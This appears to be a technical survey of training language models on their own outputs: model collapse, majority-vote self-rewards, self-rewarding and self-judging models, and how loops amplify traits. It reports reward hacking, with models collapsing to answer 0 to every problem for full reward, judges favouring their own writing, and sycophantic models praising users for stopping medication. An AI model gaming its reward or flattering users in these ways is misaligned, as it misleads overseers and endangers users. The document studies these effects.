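But variance is a poor measure of what goes wrong with images. Shi and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step, on up to 32,768 small photographs, and replaced the training data with generated images in each round. The model produced new images at first, but within several rounds it could only copy images from its training set. The generated images had gathered into many tight clusters, but the overall range they covered stayed fairly stable, so their variance would barely change. The entropy of the training set, an estimate of how much information it contains, closely tracked the loss of novelty. Choosing a high-entropy subset of images for each round slowed the decline.

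### How much fresh real data is enough?

In practice, each new collection of web data contains some new human work, but nobody can reliably separate it from generated material. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for normal distributions. Each new batch is added to all the earlier data, with a share αₜ of the batch coming from the current model and the rest from the true distribution. The fit does not distinguish generated samples from real ones.

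Let wₜ be the new batch's share of the enlarged pool. The generated part of the batch is centred on the model's current mean and leaves it where it is on average. Only the real part pulls it towards the truth, so each round multiplies the expected error of the mean by

1 − (1 − αₜ) · wₜ.

A long product of such factors shrinks to zero exactly when the terms (1 − αₜ)·wₜ sum to infinity. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution to converge to the truth.

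With equal batches, wₜ is roughly 1/t. Any fixed share of real data is then enough, even 1%, because the sum of 0.01/t over all batches is still infinite. The share can even fall toward zero if it falls slowly enough, as 1/ln t does but 1/√t does not. If no real data arrive after the first n examples, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting level, so the model neither recovers nor collapses completely.

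However, convergence can be very slow. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the size N of the pool, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it falls only as N^(−2(1 − α)), where α is the generated fraction of each batch. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. In one simulation with 90% generated data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. A perfect detector of generated data would help most when the generated fraction is above one half. With 90% to 95% generated data and a pool of a million examples, removing all the generated examples would help about as much as having 1,000 times more real data.

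The convergence is compatible with the persistent degradation in *Strong Model Collapse* if the generated data differ in quality between the two settings. If a tenth of the pool always comes from one fixed model whose mean is off by one unit, the pooled mean stays off by 0.1 however large the pool becomes. Turgeman and Tirer's loop refits the generator every round, so its output improves along with the estimate. The web contains both kinds of text, since pages written by an old model stay online after better models replace it.

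The paper's test with a diffusion model partly agreed with the theory. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever the training data included some fresh photographs, and never without them. But when a large share of the images were generated, quality stopped improving after a while, which the theory does not predict.

### Generated labels that hide the relevant variables

The result closest to self-labelling concerns screening, a step before training. When data have thousands of variables, analysts often rank them by how strongly each is related to the label, then fit a model to only the top few. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study screening when the labels come from a chain of models, each trained on the previous model's labels. The inputs are real throughout, as in the portrait example, but the ranking increasingly reflects what the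 last model learned instead of how the variables are truly related to the label.

In the simplest case, the variables are uncorrelated and each model learns from r examples of p variables, with r smaller than p. Each model captures on average only a fraction r/p of the signal, and the loss compounds. With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, about 3% of the signal is left after five rounds. Once no signal is left, the screen picks variables at random. If three of the 1,000 variables matter and the screen keeps 100, it keeps all three about once in 1,000 attempts and loses 90% of the signal on average. Retraining on perfect labels cannot repair this, because the model no longer has access to the missing variables. If the variables are correlated, irrelevant ones can rank above relevant ones, and a larger sample then only makes the wrong order more certain.

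Zhang and Chen compare keeping a fixed share of the labels real with accumulating labels over time. With a fixed share, the gap between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at that share of its original size, which may be too small to detect if the sample size is also fixed. Accumulation makes the sample grow, so smaller gaps can be detected. In their noise-free case, though, the accumulated labels preserve only the part of the signal that was visible in the first real batch. If the variables were ranked wrongly in that batch, they will also be ranked wrongly in the accumulated data.

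They also tested three screening methods on a riboflavin dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables. Under replacement, the selected variables drifted away from those the methods would have selected with real labels. Keeping half the labels real helped. Accumulation gave the lowest final prediction loss with all three methods, but it preserved the original selection less reliably for the method based on mutual information.

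### When feedback keeps a bias bounded

If new human labels keep arriving, a simple condition can limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a growing dataset that gains m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples each round. They track a bias, such as how often the model predicts a certain label compared with how often people assign it. Their condition is that a newly trained model reproduces the bias of its training data to within δ, whatever the labels are. They also assume that this gap does not widen as the dataset grows. The bias then never exceeds its human level by more than

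((m + k)/m) · δ.

This is the error recursion from earlier with a = k/(m + k) and b = δ. In the long run, only model-labelled examples carry the excess bias into the next round, and training adds at most δ. The limit on the excess bias is 5δ if 80% of new labels come from the model and 2δ if half do.

Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its output. Suppose the model cannot tell apart a set of photographs, two thirds of them labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". If it always gives the most probable label, it labels everyone a nurse, and the next training set contains more nurses than the last. If it instead picks labels at random in proportion to their probability, it makes more mistakes on individual photographs but keeps the ratio at two to one.

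Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly followed this pattern. In an image dataset that was half dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the dataset grew. In a scene-description task, the first model already exaggerated the gender imbalance in its data by 20 points, so the bound gave no guarantee, and the imbalance became almost total within 16 rounds.

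They also had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences that people had begun. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so some of the collapse they observed may come from that choice and not from generated data itself.

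The guarantee assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution and that only the model's labels for them feed back into training. It therefore does not cover cases where the input distribution drifts or the model writes its own prompts.

### What gets published

So far, we have assumed that everything a model generates goes back into training. In reality, people delete poor drafts, programmers discard code that fails its tests, and search engines rank some pages low. Such selection changes frequencies much faster than chance does. Suppose a phrase makes up 10% of a corpus and editors accept it 10% less often than its alternatives. After 20 generations, its share falls to about 1.3%. In a corpus of 120,000 such phrases, random drift alone would typically change its share by about 0.4 percentage points over the same period. A larger corpus would reduce drift further without weakening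 selection.

Riis studies selection with models that predict the next word from a short window but can look several words ahead before choosing. If the models simply publish what they generate, the corpus loses all structure longer than their window. Looking ahead then brings no benefit, because the text contains no such structure. The longer structure survives if publication instead favors text that meets a standard short-window text cannot meet, such as a proof that must be correct from beginning to end. Riis proves this only for gradual preferences, not for strict pass-or-fail filters, and the models are far simpler than modern language models.

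A filter can preserve one kind of variety and remove another. In the Conan Doyle experiment, Riis rejected words that would soon lead the model into sequences it had never encountered. The model could then use its full two-word context for longer, but its text became more repetitive. Zhang and Chen cite work by Qiao and colleagues (2026) in which biased selection sped up collapse, whereas Shi and colleagues slowed it by selecting for variety. A filter's effect therefore depends largely on its standard for selection. Tests and proof checkers provide a standard from outside the loop, but Riis notes that in open-ended prose a filter may only reinforce existing preferences. The same could happen when another model judges the text.

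Even a good filter removes information that later models may need. Models can learn what a correct result looks like from finished proofs and working code. Failed attempts would show them how to search for a proof or find a bug, but authors are least likely to publish those.

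## What happens when a language model grades its own answers?

When a language model grades its own answers, the grade can be a written critique, a score, a choice between two answers, or a count of how often the model gives each answer. Each of these is a proxy reward, a training signal that stands in for the real goal.

### Critiques, scores and votes

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own revised answers. The model first answers a request meant to provoke something harmful. It then criticises and rewrites its answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list written by people. After several revisions, the researchers fine-tune a model on the final answers. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model is trained on the judge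 model's choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers during training. They first fine-tuned it on a small set of human-written answers and on examples of grading based on human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote several answers to each request and scored them out of five against written criteria. It was then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The updated model judged the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, on a test graded by another model, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its answers had become longer.

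Majority-vote training needs no written standard. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treat the most common final answer as correct. Suppose 14 attempts give the answer 12, ten give 15 and the rest are scattered. The 14 matching attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.44. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so if the right answer is 15, the ten correct attempts become less likely. The next vote uses answers from the updated model, so the label can change.

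In January 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Claude's new constitution*, that its model Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that ranks its own answers against written rubrics on tasks with no automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which rules rather than learned judges checked answers to reasoning problems. The developers avoided learned judges there because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, but they still used a reward model to score general requests. These documents show that developers use model-made grades to train major models, but not how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from those grades.

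### A rise followed by a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics. They trained it separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset; DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems; and 919 older problems from AIME, an American competition. They then measured its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

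Peak accuracy on these held-out problems was about double the original model's, whichever collection the model had trained on. On MATH and AIME, the peak roughly matched the peak from training with the true answers. On DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from training with the true answers.

But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers continued to improve the model. With 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps, so the decline began before any problem repeated. On MATH, a similar collapse came after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

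As accuracy fell, the average reward and the model's distance from the original model both jumped. This distance measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to each next token. The training penalised it, but with a weight of only 0.001. After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

### Why the same answer to everything earns full reward

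With many attempts per problem, the average reward is close to the probability of the model's most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all attempts at a problem give the same answer. A model that solves every problem correctly earns this maximum, but so does one that always answers 0, which is much easier to learn.

Once all attempts at a problem give the same answer, each reward equals the average and the problem has no further effect on training. This may explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that a small set then stops providing a training signal, before training can push the model toward a general shortcut. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still differ, so training continues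 to reward a habit that makes attempts agree on any problem.

A model can still reason correctly after learning this shortcut. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper prints two later attempts. In one, the model correctly works out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both attempts received full reward because all the other attempts gave the same answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward did not depend on whether the answer followed from the working. Rahman and colleagues describe the answer as independent of the problem, though two examples do not show that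 the model answered 0 to every question.

### Dependence on model and subject

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting as a proxy reward improved only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which got better at both mathematics and science. Ordinary Qwen models and Meta's Llama models got worse under prolonged training even as their training reward rose. A second proxy reward, the model's confidence in each next token, led to collapse in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps for the specialised model on mathematics.

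The Llama result changed after more training on outside data. Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out and the final answers checked. Majority-vote training then raised its accuracy. The same preparation without the written reasoning did not help. A model's ability to learn from its own votes thus depends heavily on its earlier training.

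Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models on unlabelled test questions. The table shows the models' accuracy on competition-style problems from MATH-500 and on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, before and after majority-vote training. The "after" scores come from the end of training, not from the best point during training.

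| | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

Initial accuracy alone does not predict these results. The smallest Qwen model improved from 22.0% to 33.6% on another set of competition problems but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on MMLU-Pro. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 10.9% is about what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. The model's answers may converge on one letter more easily when there are only ten options.

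The same model also failed on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8% and almost all of its majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement among its attempts approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. This run is weak evidence about capable models, because there was hardly any accuracy to lose, but it shows that agreement can rise to nearly 100% with almost no correct labels.

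More attempts per problem do not solve this. Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong label. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that a less probable answer happens to win, or the model's most probable answer may itself be wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one attempt is correct. If ρ is above one half, the chance that a vote among m attempts picks the wrong answer is at most

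exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is below one half, the chance that the vote is wrong is at least 1 minus this quantity. For ρ = 0.7, the vote is wrong at most 7.7% of the time with 32 attempts and 0.6% with 64. For ρ = 0.3, it is wrong at least 92.3% of the time with 32 attempts and 99.4% with 64. Extra attempts therefore make the label more consistent whether or not it is correct, and a confident mistake can't be distinguished from a confident correct answer within the loop.

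### How wrong votes can still teach

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that batching explains how training a model on votes among its own answers could double its accuracy, even though a vote only returns the answer the model already gives most often. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels.

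Let G be the adjustment that true labels would produce. Wilson and colleagues write the adjustment from majority votes as

(1 − β)·G + E,

where β is the share of the useful step that the votes fail to deliver, and E is a push in an unrelated direction. A positive β acts much like a slower learning rate, whereas E leads the model astray. The size of E relative to G depends on whether the errors resemble one another. To illustrate their formula, suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that each wrong label pushes about as hard as a typical right one, and that the useful pushes have an average similarity of 0.02 between problems.

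| Problems in the batch | E relative to G, unrelated errors | E relative to G, errors as similar as the useful pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

As the batch grows, unrelated errors shrink towards zero, just as random pushes on a decision boundary mostly cancel, but similar errors never fall below 30% of the useful adjustment.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting update with the true one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated one, and a negative value means a partly opposite one. When they changed rewards at random, the value stayed at about 1 even with 30% of them wrong. When they instead used a rule based on length, penalising the longest correct attempts and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the value was 0.29 with 20% of the rewards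 wrong and −0.13 with 31% wrong. Majority voting had an effect similar to the random changes, with 7.5% of attempts given the wrong reward and a value of 0.997.

Training on its own majority answers can improve a model even on problems where those answers are wrong. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update raised expected accuracy on 82% of them because of what the model learned from the other problems. Of 134 difficult held-out problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. Within 20 steps, the majority answer became right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

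These results are hard to extend to long training. The runs lasted only about 20 steps of 256 problems, or 5,120 problems in all, and Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Training on true answers also worked much better than training on votes. When the model answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its majority answer was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues tracked the errors for nine steps and found that the total grew roughly as T^0.59, where T is the number of steps. This is only slightly faster than the T^0.54 they measured for errors in random directions, but it suggests that successive errors had begun to share a direction.

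Wilson and colleagues' account may also help explain the collapse. As long as a model makes a different mistake on each problem, its wrong votes largely cancel. If a habit such as answering 0 begins to win votes on many problems, those errors all shift the model in the same direction, and a larger batch cannot remove them. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16 problems, too few for even unrelated errors to cancel much within a step. The small batches may have contributed to the collapse, although unrelated errors can still cancel over successive steps.

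Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels do less damage if they don't change with the model. They replaced some correct answers with the original model's most common wrong answer and kept these labels fixed throughout training. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama began to deteriorate at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems.

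### What the guarantee for self-rewarding covers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured improvement over only two rounds. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect further rounds to succeed. They study a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it, instead of a written judgement.

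In an ideal round of their method, training raises the probability of each answer to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting β controls how far the model may move. With β = 1, the probabilities are squared, so a model split 60:40 between two answers moves to about 69:31 after one round, 84:16 after two and 96:4 after three. As with Tent's entropy penalty, the favourite answer gains probability even if it is wrong, and in this ideal case the favourite never changes. In a real model, learning on one request can change the favourite answer to another, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, but the reward does not steer that change towards the correct answer.

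The theorem concerns how often the model remains unsure. Let n be the number of answer pairs per round and T the number of rounds. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of requests on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

(1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any request in any round, and γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the most likely answer and the second most likely. For the starting model, κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely answer, so κ₀ is large when the model gives even its most likely answers low probability.

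Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. However, their definition of c includes the starting model. Every favourite answer then has a probability of at least c, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. Further rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half.

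The bound is also weak for long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000035, and 1/√c is at least 169. If the omitted constants are close to 1, n must exceed about 28,000 for the bound to fall below 1, even before the division by γ and δ. The theorem also assumes that the family of models contains the ideal solution to each round and that c and γ stay above zero throughout.

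More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct or preferred by people. A model that always answers 0 with certainty would satisfy it. The theorem gives conditions under which self-rewarding stabilizes, but the result may still be bad.

### Judges that favour their own writing

A learned judge is more likely than a vote to make the same mistake on every request, because it applies the same preferences to all of them. Wilson and colleagues also measured how closely the updates produced by different rewards matched the true direction. Updates from an off-the-shelf reward model were close, at 0.98, but measurably off. The figure was 0.90 for a reward based on the model's confidence and −0.42 for one that simply favoured longer answers. Even a small preference shared across requests can add up over many rounds.

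A language model acting as a judge may prefer its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models compare and score summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human readers considered them equally good. The models could also recognise their own summaries more often than chance, and their preference for them grew as fine-tuning made them better at recognising them. This supports the idea that recognition contributes to the preference, but both could also depend on a third factor, such as how familiar the wording is to the model.

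*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the bias through repeated self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without changing its weights. The study tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. Rewriting made the text more fluent and easier to understand, but widened the gap between the model's rating of its work and the measured quality. Larger models showed less bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it. In Constitutional AI, a model also critiques and revises its own answers, and the revised answers then become training data.

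A model may be right to prefer its own answer if that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified preferences from mistaken ones by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of that preference was justified because their answers were right more often. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was also more likely to prefer its wrong answer, so a judge may be more accurate overall and still be least reliable on its own errors. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

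### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used it only to track accuracy. Accuracy on this set peaked at almost the same step as on the other test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain. The known answers made it possible to detect when the model's agreement with itself no longer tracked its accuracy. This works if the small set resembles the tasks that matter and if accuracy on the set and on those tasks peaks at about the same time.

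Shafayat and colleagues also took the votes once from the original model and kept them as fixed labels. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing votes. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the useful update. Both results can hold if fixed labels make the useful steps smaller but a longer run still reaches a similar accuracy.

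A compromise is to let the labels change slowly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the votes from an averaged teacher, which follows the trained model quickly at first and more slowly later. In another version, the model answers a problem and a rephrased copy, and the majority answer to each is the label for the other. Qwen3-8B trained on MATH scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with ordinary majority voting, 80.8% with the teacher, 81.2% with rephrased problems and 82.6% with true answers as labels. On AIME 2024, however, ordinary voting did slightly better than either variant. Rephrasing makes a shortcut harder to find but does not remove it, since a model that answers 0 to both versions still earns full reward.

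The choice of problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy continued to improve over three full passes and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed, which needs no labels, worked about as well as choosing them by true accuracy. But strong agreement is useful only while it still correlates with correctness, so it is safer to select the problems before training than during it.

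### Checks that do not depend on the model's opinion

Checking attempts with a program can overturn a wrong majority. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the attempt's final answer, the attempt counts as several votes, five in the best-performing setting. With that setting, if 30 attempts agree on a wrong answer and fail the check, while eight reach the right answer and pass, the right answer wins by 40 votes to 30.

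This method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three sets of mathematics problems. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under majority-vote training. Some of the gain remained when the trained model wrote the checking programs itself, without another model's help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 16.7%, and two other models kept most of their improvement.

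The difference was greater on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. With a logic solver checking the attempts, accuracy rose to 78.5%. A solver can test whether an answer is consistent with every statement in a puzzle, so it can reject a wrong answer even when all the attempts agree on it.

Errors in the translation into code make the check less reliable. One of the verifiers judged just 73.2% of attempts correctly, although the Python interpreter made no errors. Discarding every attempt that failed the check was therefore less reliable than giving extra weight to those that passed. With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than with plain voting. Letting the trained model run code while solving the problems, and then voting on the results, made performance worse, perhaps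 because coding mistakes mixed with reasoning mistakes.

No program can check most essays or advice. For such tasks, the *Kimi K2* report describes having the model rank its own answers against rubrics. Developers also keep training the model's judging on problems with checkable solutions, so that its standard does not depend only on its earlier verdicts. The method relies on the assumption that becoming more accurate about mathematics and code also makes the model a better judge of writing.

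## Can such a loop move a model's values?

If the label is a preference, such as which of two pieces of advice is better, there may be no true label, so measuring error requires a reference value. Suppose a model recommends the riskier of two gambles 30% of the time, and 50% of the time after five rounds of training on its own answers. It has moved 20 points from where it started. If its users would want the riskier gamble half the time, its error has fallen from 20 points to zero, but if they would want it 10% of the time, its error has doubled from 20 points to 40.

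The original model is a convenient reference because developers can keep a copy of it, but it may be the wrong standard. A model that flattered its users from the start shows no drift if it still flatters them five rounds later. What counts as good advice can also change while the model stays the same.

A good score on an alignment test does not show that a model's values are good, either. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows this in a simulation that uses no trained models. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has both an alignment test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. The average true value ends at about 0.40 if score and value are perfectly correlated, and at about −0.03 if they are unrelated. In the unrelated case, 35% of the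 surviving beliefs are harmful but score well. The final test scores hardly differ between the two cases.

### How selection moves a trait

Animal breeders have a formula for this kind of change. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest sheep, the next generation is heavier by some fraction of the difference between the chosen sheep and the whole flock. In a loop where a judge picks the answers for the next round of training, that difference is roughly

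average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ i · spread · agreement.

The spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidate answers to a prompt. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. The factor i, called selection intensity, depends on how many candidates the judge keeps.

Suppose the judge keeps two of six candidates and its scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best of the six scores 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best 0.64. The average of these is 0.95, so i is close enough to 1 to leave out. This is a coincidence, since i would be 1.27 if the judge kept one of six, and about 2.5 if it kept the best of 100.

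If three of the six candidates choose a risky gamble (scored 1) and three choose a safe one (scored 0), the average and the spread are both 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the kept answers average about 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.70, or 0.69 with the factor of 0.95. If five of the six candidates are risky, the spread is 0.37 and the same judge adds only 0.15. If all six are risky, the spread is zero and no judge can move the trait. Agreement can be positive even when the judge does not favour risk itself, for example if it rates confident answers higher and the risky answers sound more confident.

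An experiment from July 2026 tested this arithmetic on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Fine-tuning first gave the models either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency towards insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept two, and the model trained on those. The trait was then measured again with separate prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gambling score was the share of risky choices. The insecure-code score was based on how insecure the model's self-described coding habits were, which may differ from the code it writes.

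The product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from their pool, but this is mostly arithmetic. A more informative finding is that training moved the model to about the average of the kept answers, with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change, so many of these runs moved a long way, mostly in their first rounds.

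Chance also played a large part. Each measurement uses a limited number of answers, the judge's picks vary around their expected average, and training does not land exactly on the average of the kept answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. Training also changes the candidates, and a judge that favours a trait in one set may not favour it in the next. A forecast that holds the agreement at its first-round value does not account for this.

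The project lasted five weeks and covered two traits, short loops and one kind of training, so the size of its forecast errors may not carry over to larger systems. The arithmetic is more general and also applies to loops without a judge. Nothing selects among the answers in such a loop, so agreement is zero and the trait should change only through chance and imperfect copying.

### Copying without selection

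Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested such loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, then had it answer open-ended questions about personal dilemmas. They trained a fresh copy of the initial model on all the answers and repeated the cycle with the new model.

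The seven traits were a mystical and effusive tone, misalignment (reckless financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and contempt for humanity. For each trait, another model scored the answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplified if it scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait in at least one cycle from the fourth onward.

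In this setting, traits mostly faded or stayed the same, but superstitious optimism grew when the first model had 24 training examples and each later one had 30 or 40. When the first model had 26 examples, this trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made copying more faithful but did not make traits grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone stayed about constant, and in another test it lasted 20 cycles without increasing.

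The second method replaced answers with free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, how models learn from web text. Across four models, three traits and various amounts of data, the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Roe and colleagues then tried to replicate runs in which a trait had grown under the first method. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random seeds, 43 of 170 replications showed growth. Of these, 36 involved hopelessness and none involved superstitious optimism. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 replications showed growth. That result makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 18 raised the first model's score from about 5%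 to above 80%, so a small difference in training could leave the first model without the trait.

Traits that did grow usually damaged the text. The most superstitious model wrote little except lucky emojis, and the most hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since people would notice and reject such a model. Sycophancy was an exception, as some models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

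### Preference training that builds on itself

The third method, preference training with DPO, produced reliable growth. In each cycle, the latest model's answers counted as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. Training then continued from the latest model. This setup represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version.

A simple sketch shows why the trait can compound. Let x be how far the trait has moved from the initial model, and suppose that each cycle pushes the model by a fraction η of the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Then

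x(t+1) = (1 + η) · x(t) if training continues from the latest model,

x(t+1) = η · x(t) if it restarts from the initial model.

This is the same error recursion, with a = 1 + η or a = η. For η = 0.3, a one-point shift grows to 2.9 points after four cycles if a = 1 + η and shrinks to less than 0.01 points if a = η.

The experiments roughly followed this pattern. Under continued training of Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The traits began near the initial model's level, and some ended at an extreme. Restarting from the initial model removed nearly all of this growth. Some growth remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, which would make η larger, and it stopped after the second cycle.

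| | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the latest model's output | Growth rare and fragile | No more growth in the cases tested |
| Prefer it to the initial model's output | Growth mostly absent | Growth reliable for some traits |

Neither continued training nor a preference for new answers was enough by itself to move the model's values. A model trained to imitate its predecessor has nothing left to learn once it has copied it. Comparison with the initial model keeps pushing the model further from that starting point. The model also kept moving away when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back, provided each version had slightly more of the trait than the one before.

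Continued preference training also damaged the text less. Sentences became very short, but coherence scores mostly stayed high, so the trait could become strong while the model still seemed to work. The weak point of this evidence is its assumption about users. If they like a little optimism but dislike a lot, their choices would eventually push the model toward less optimism.

### Where in training values change

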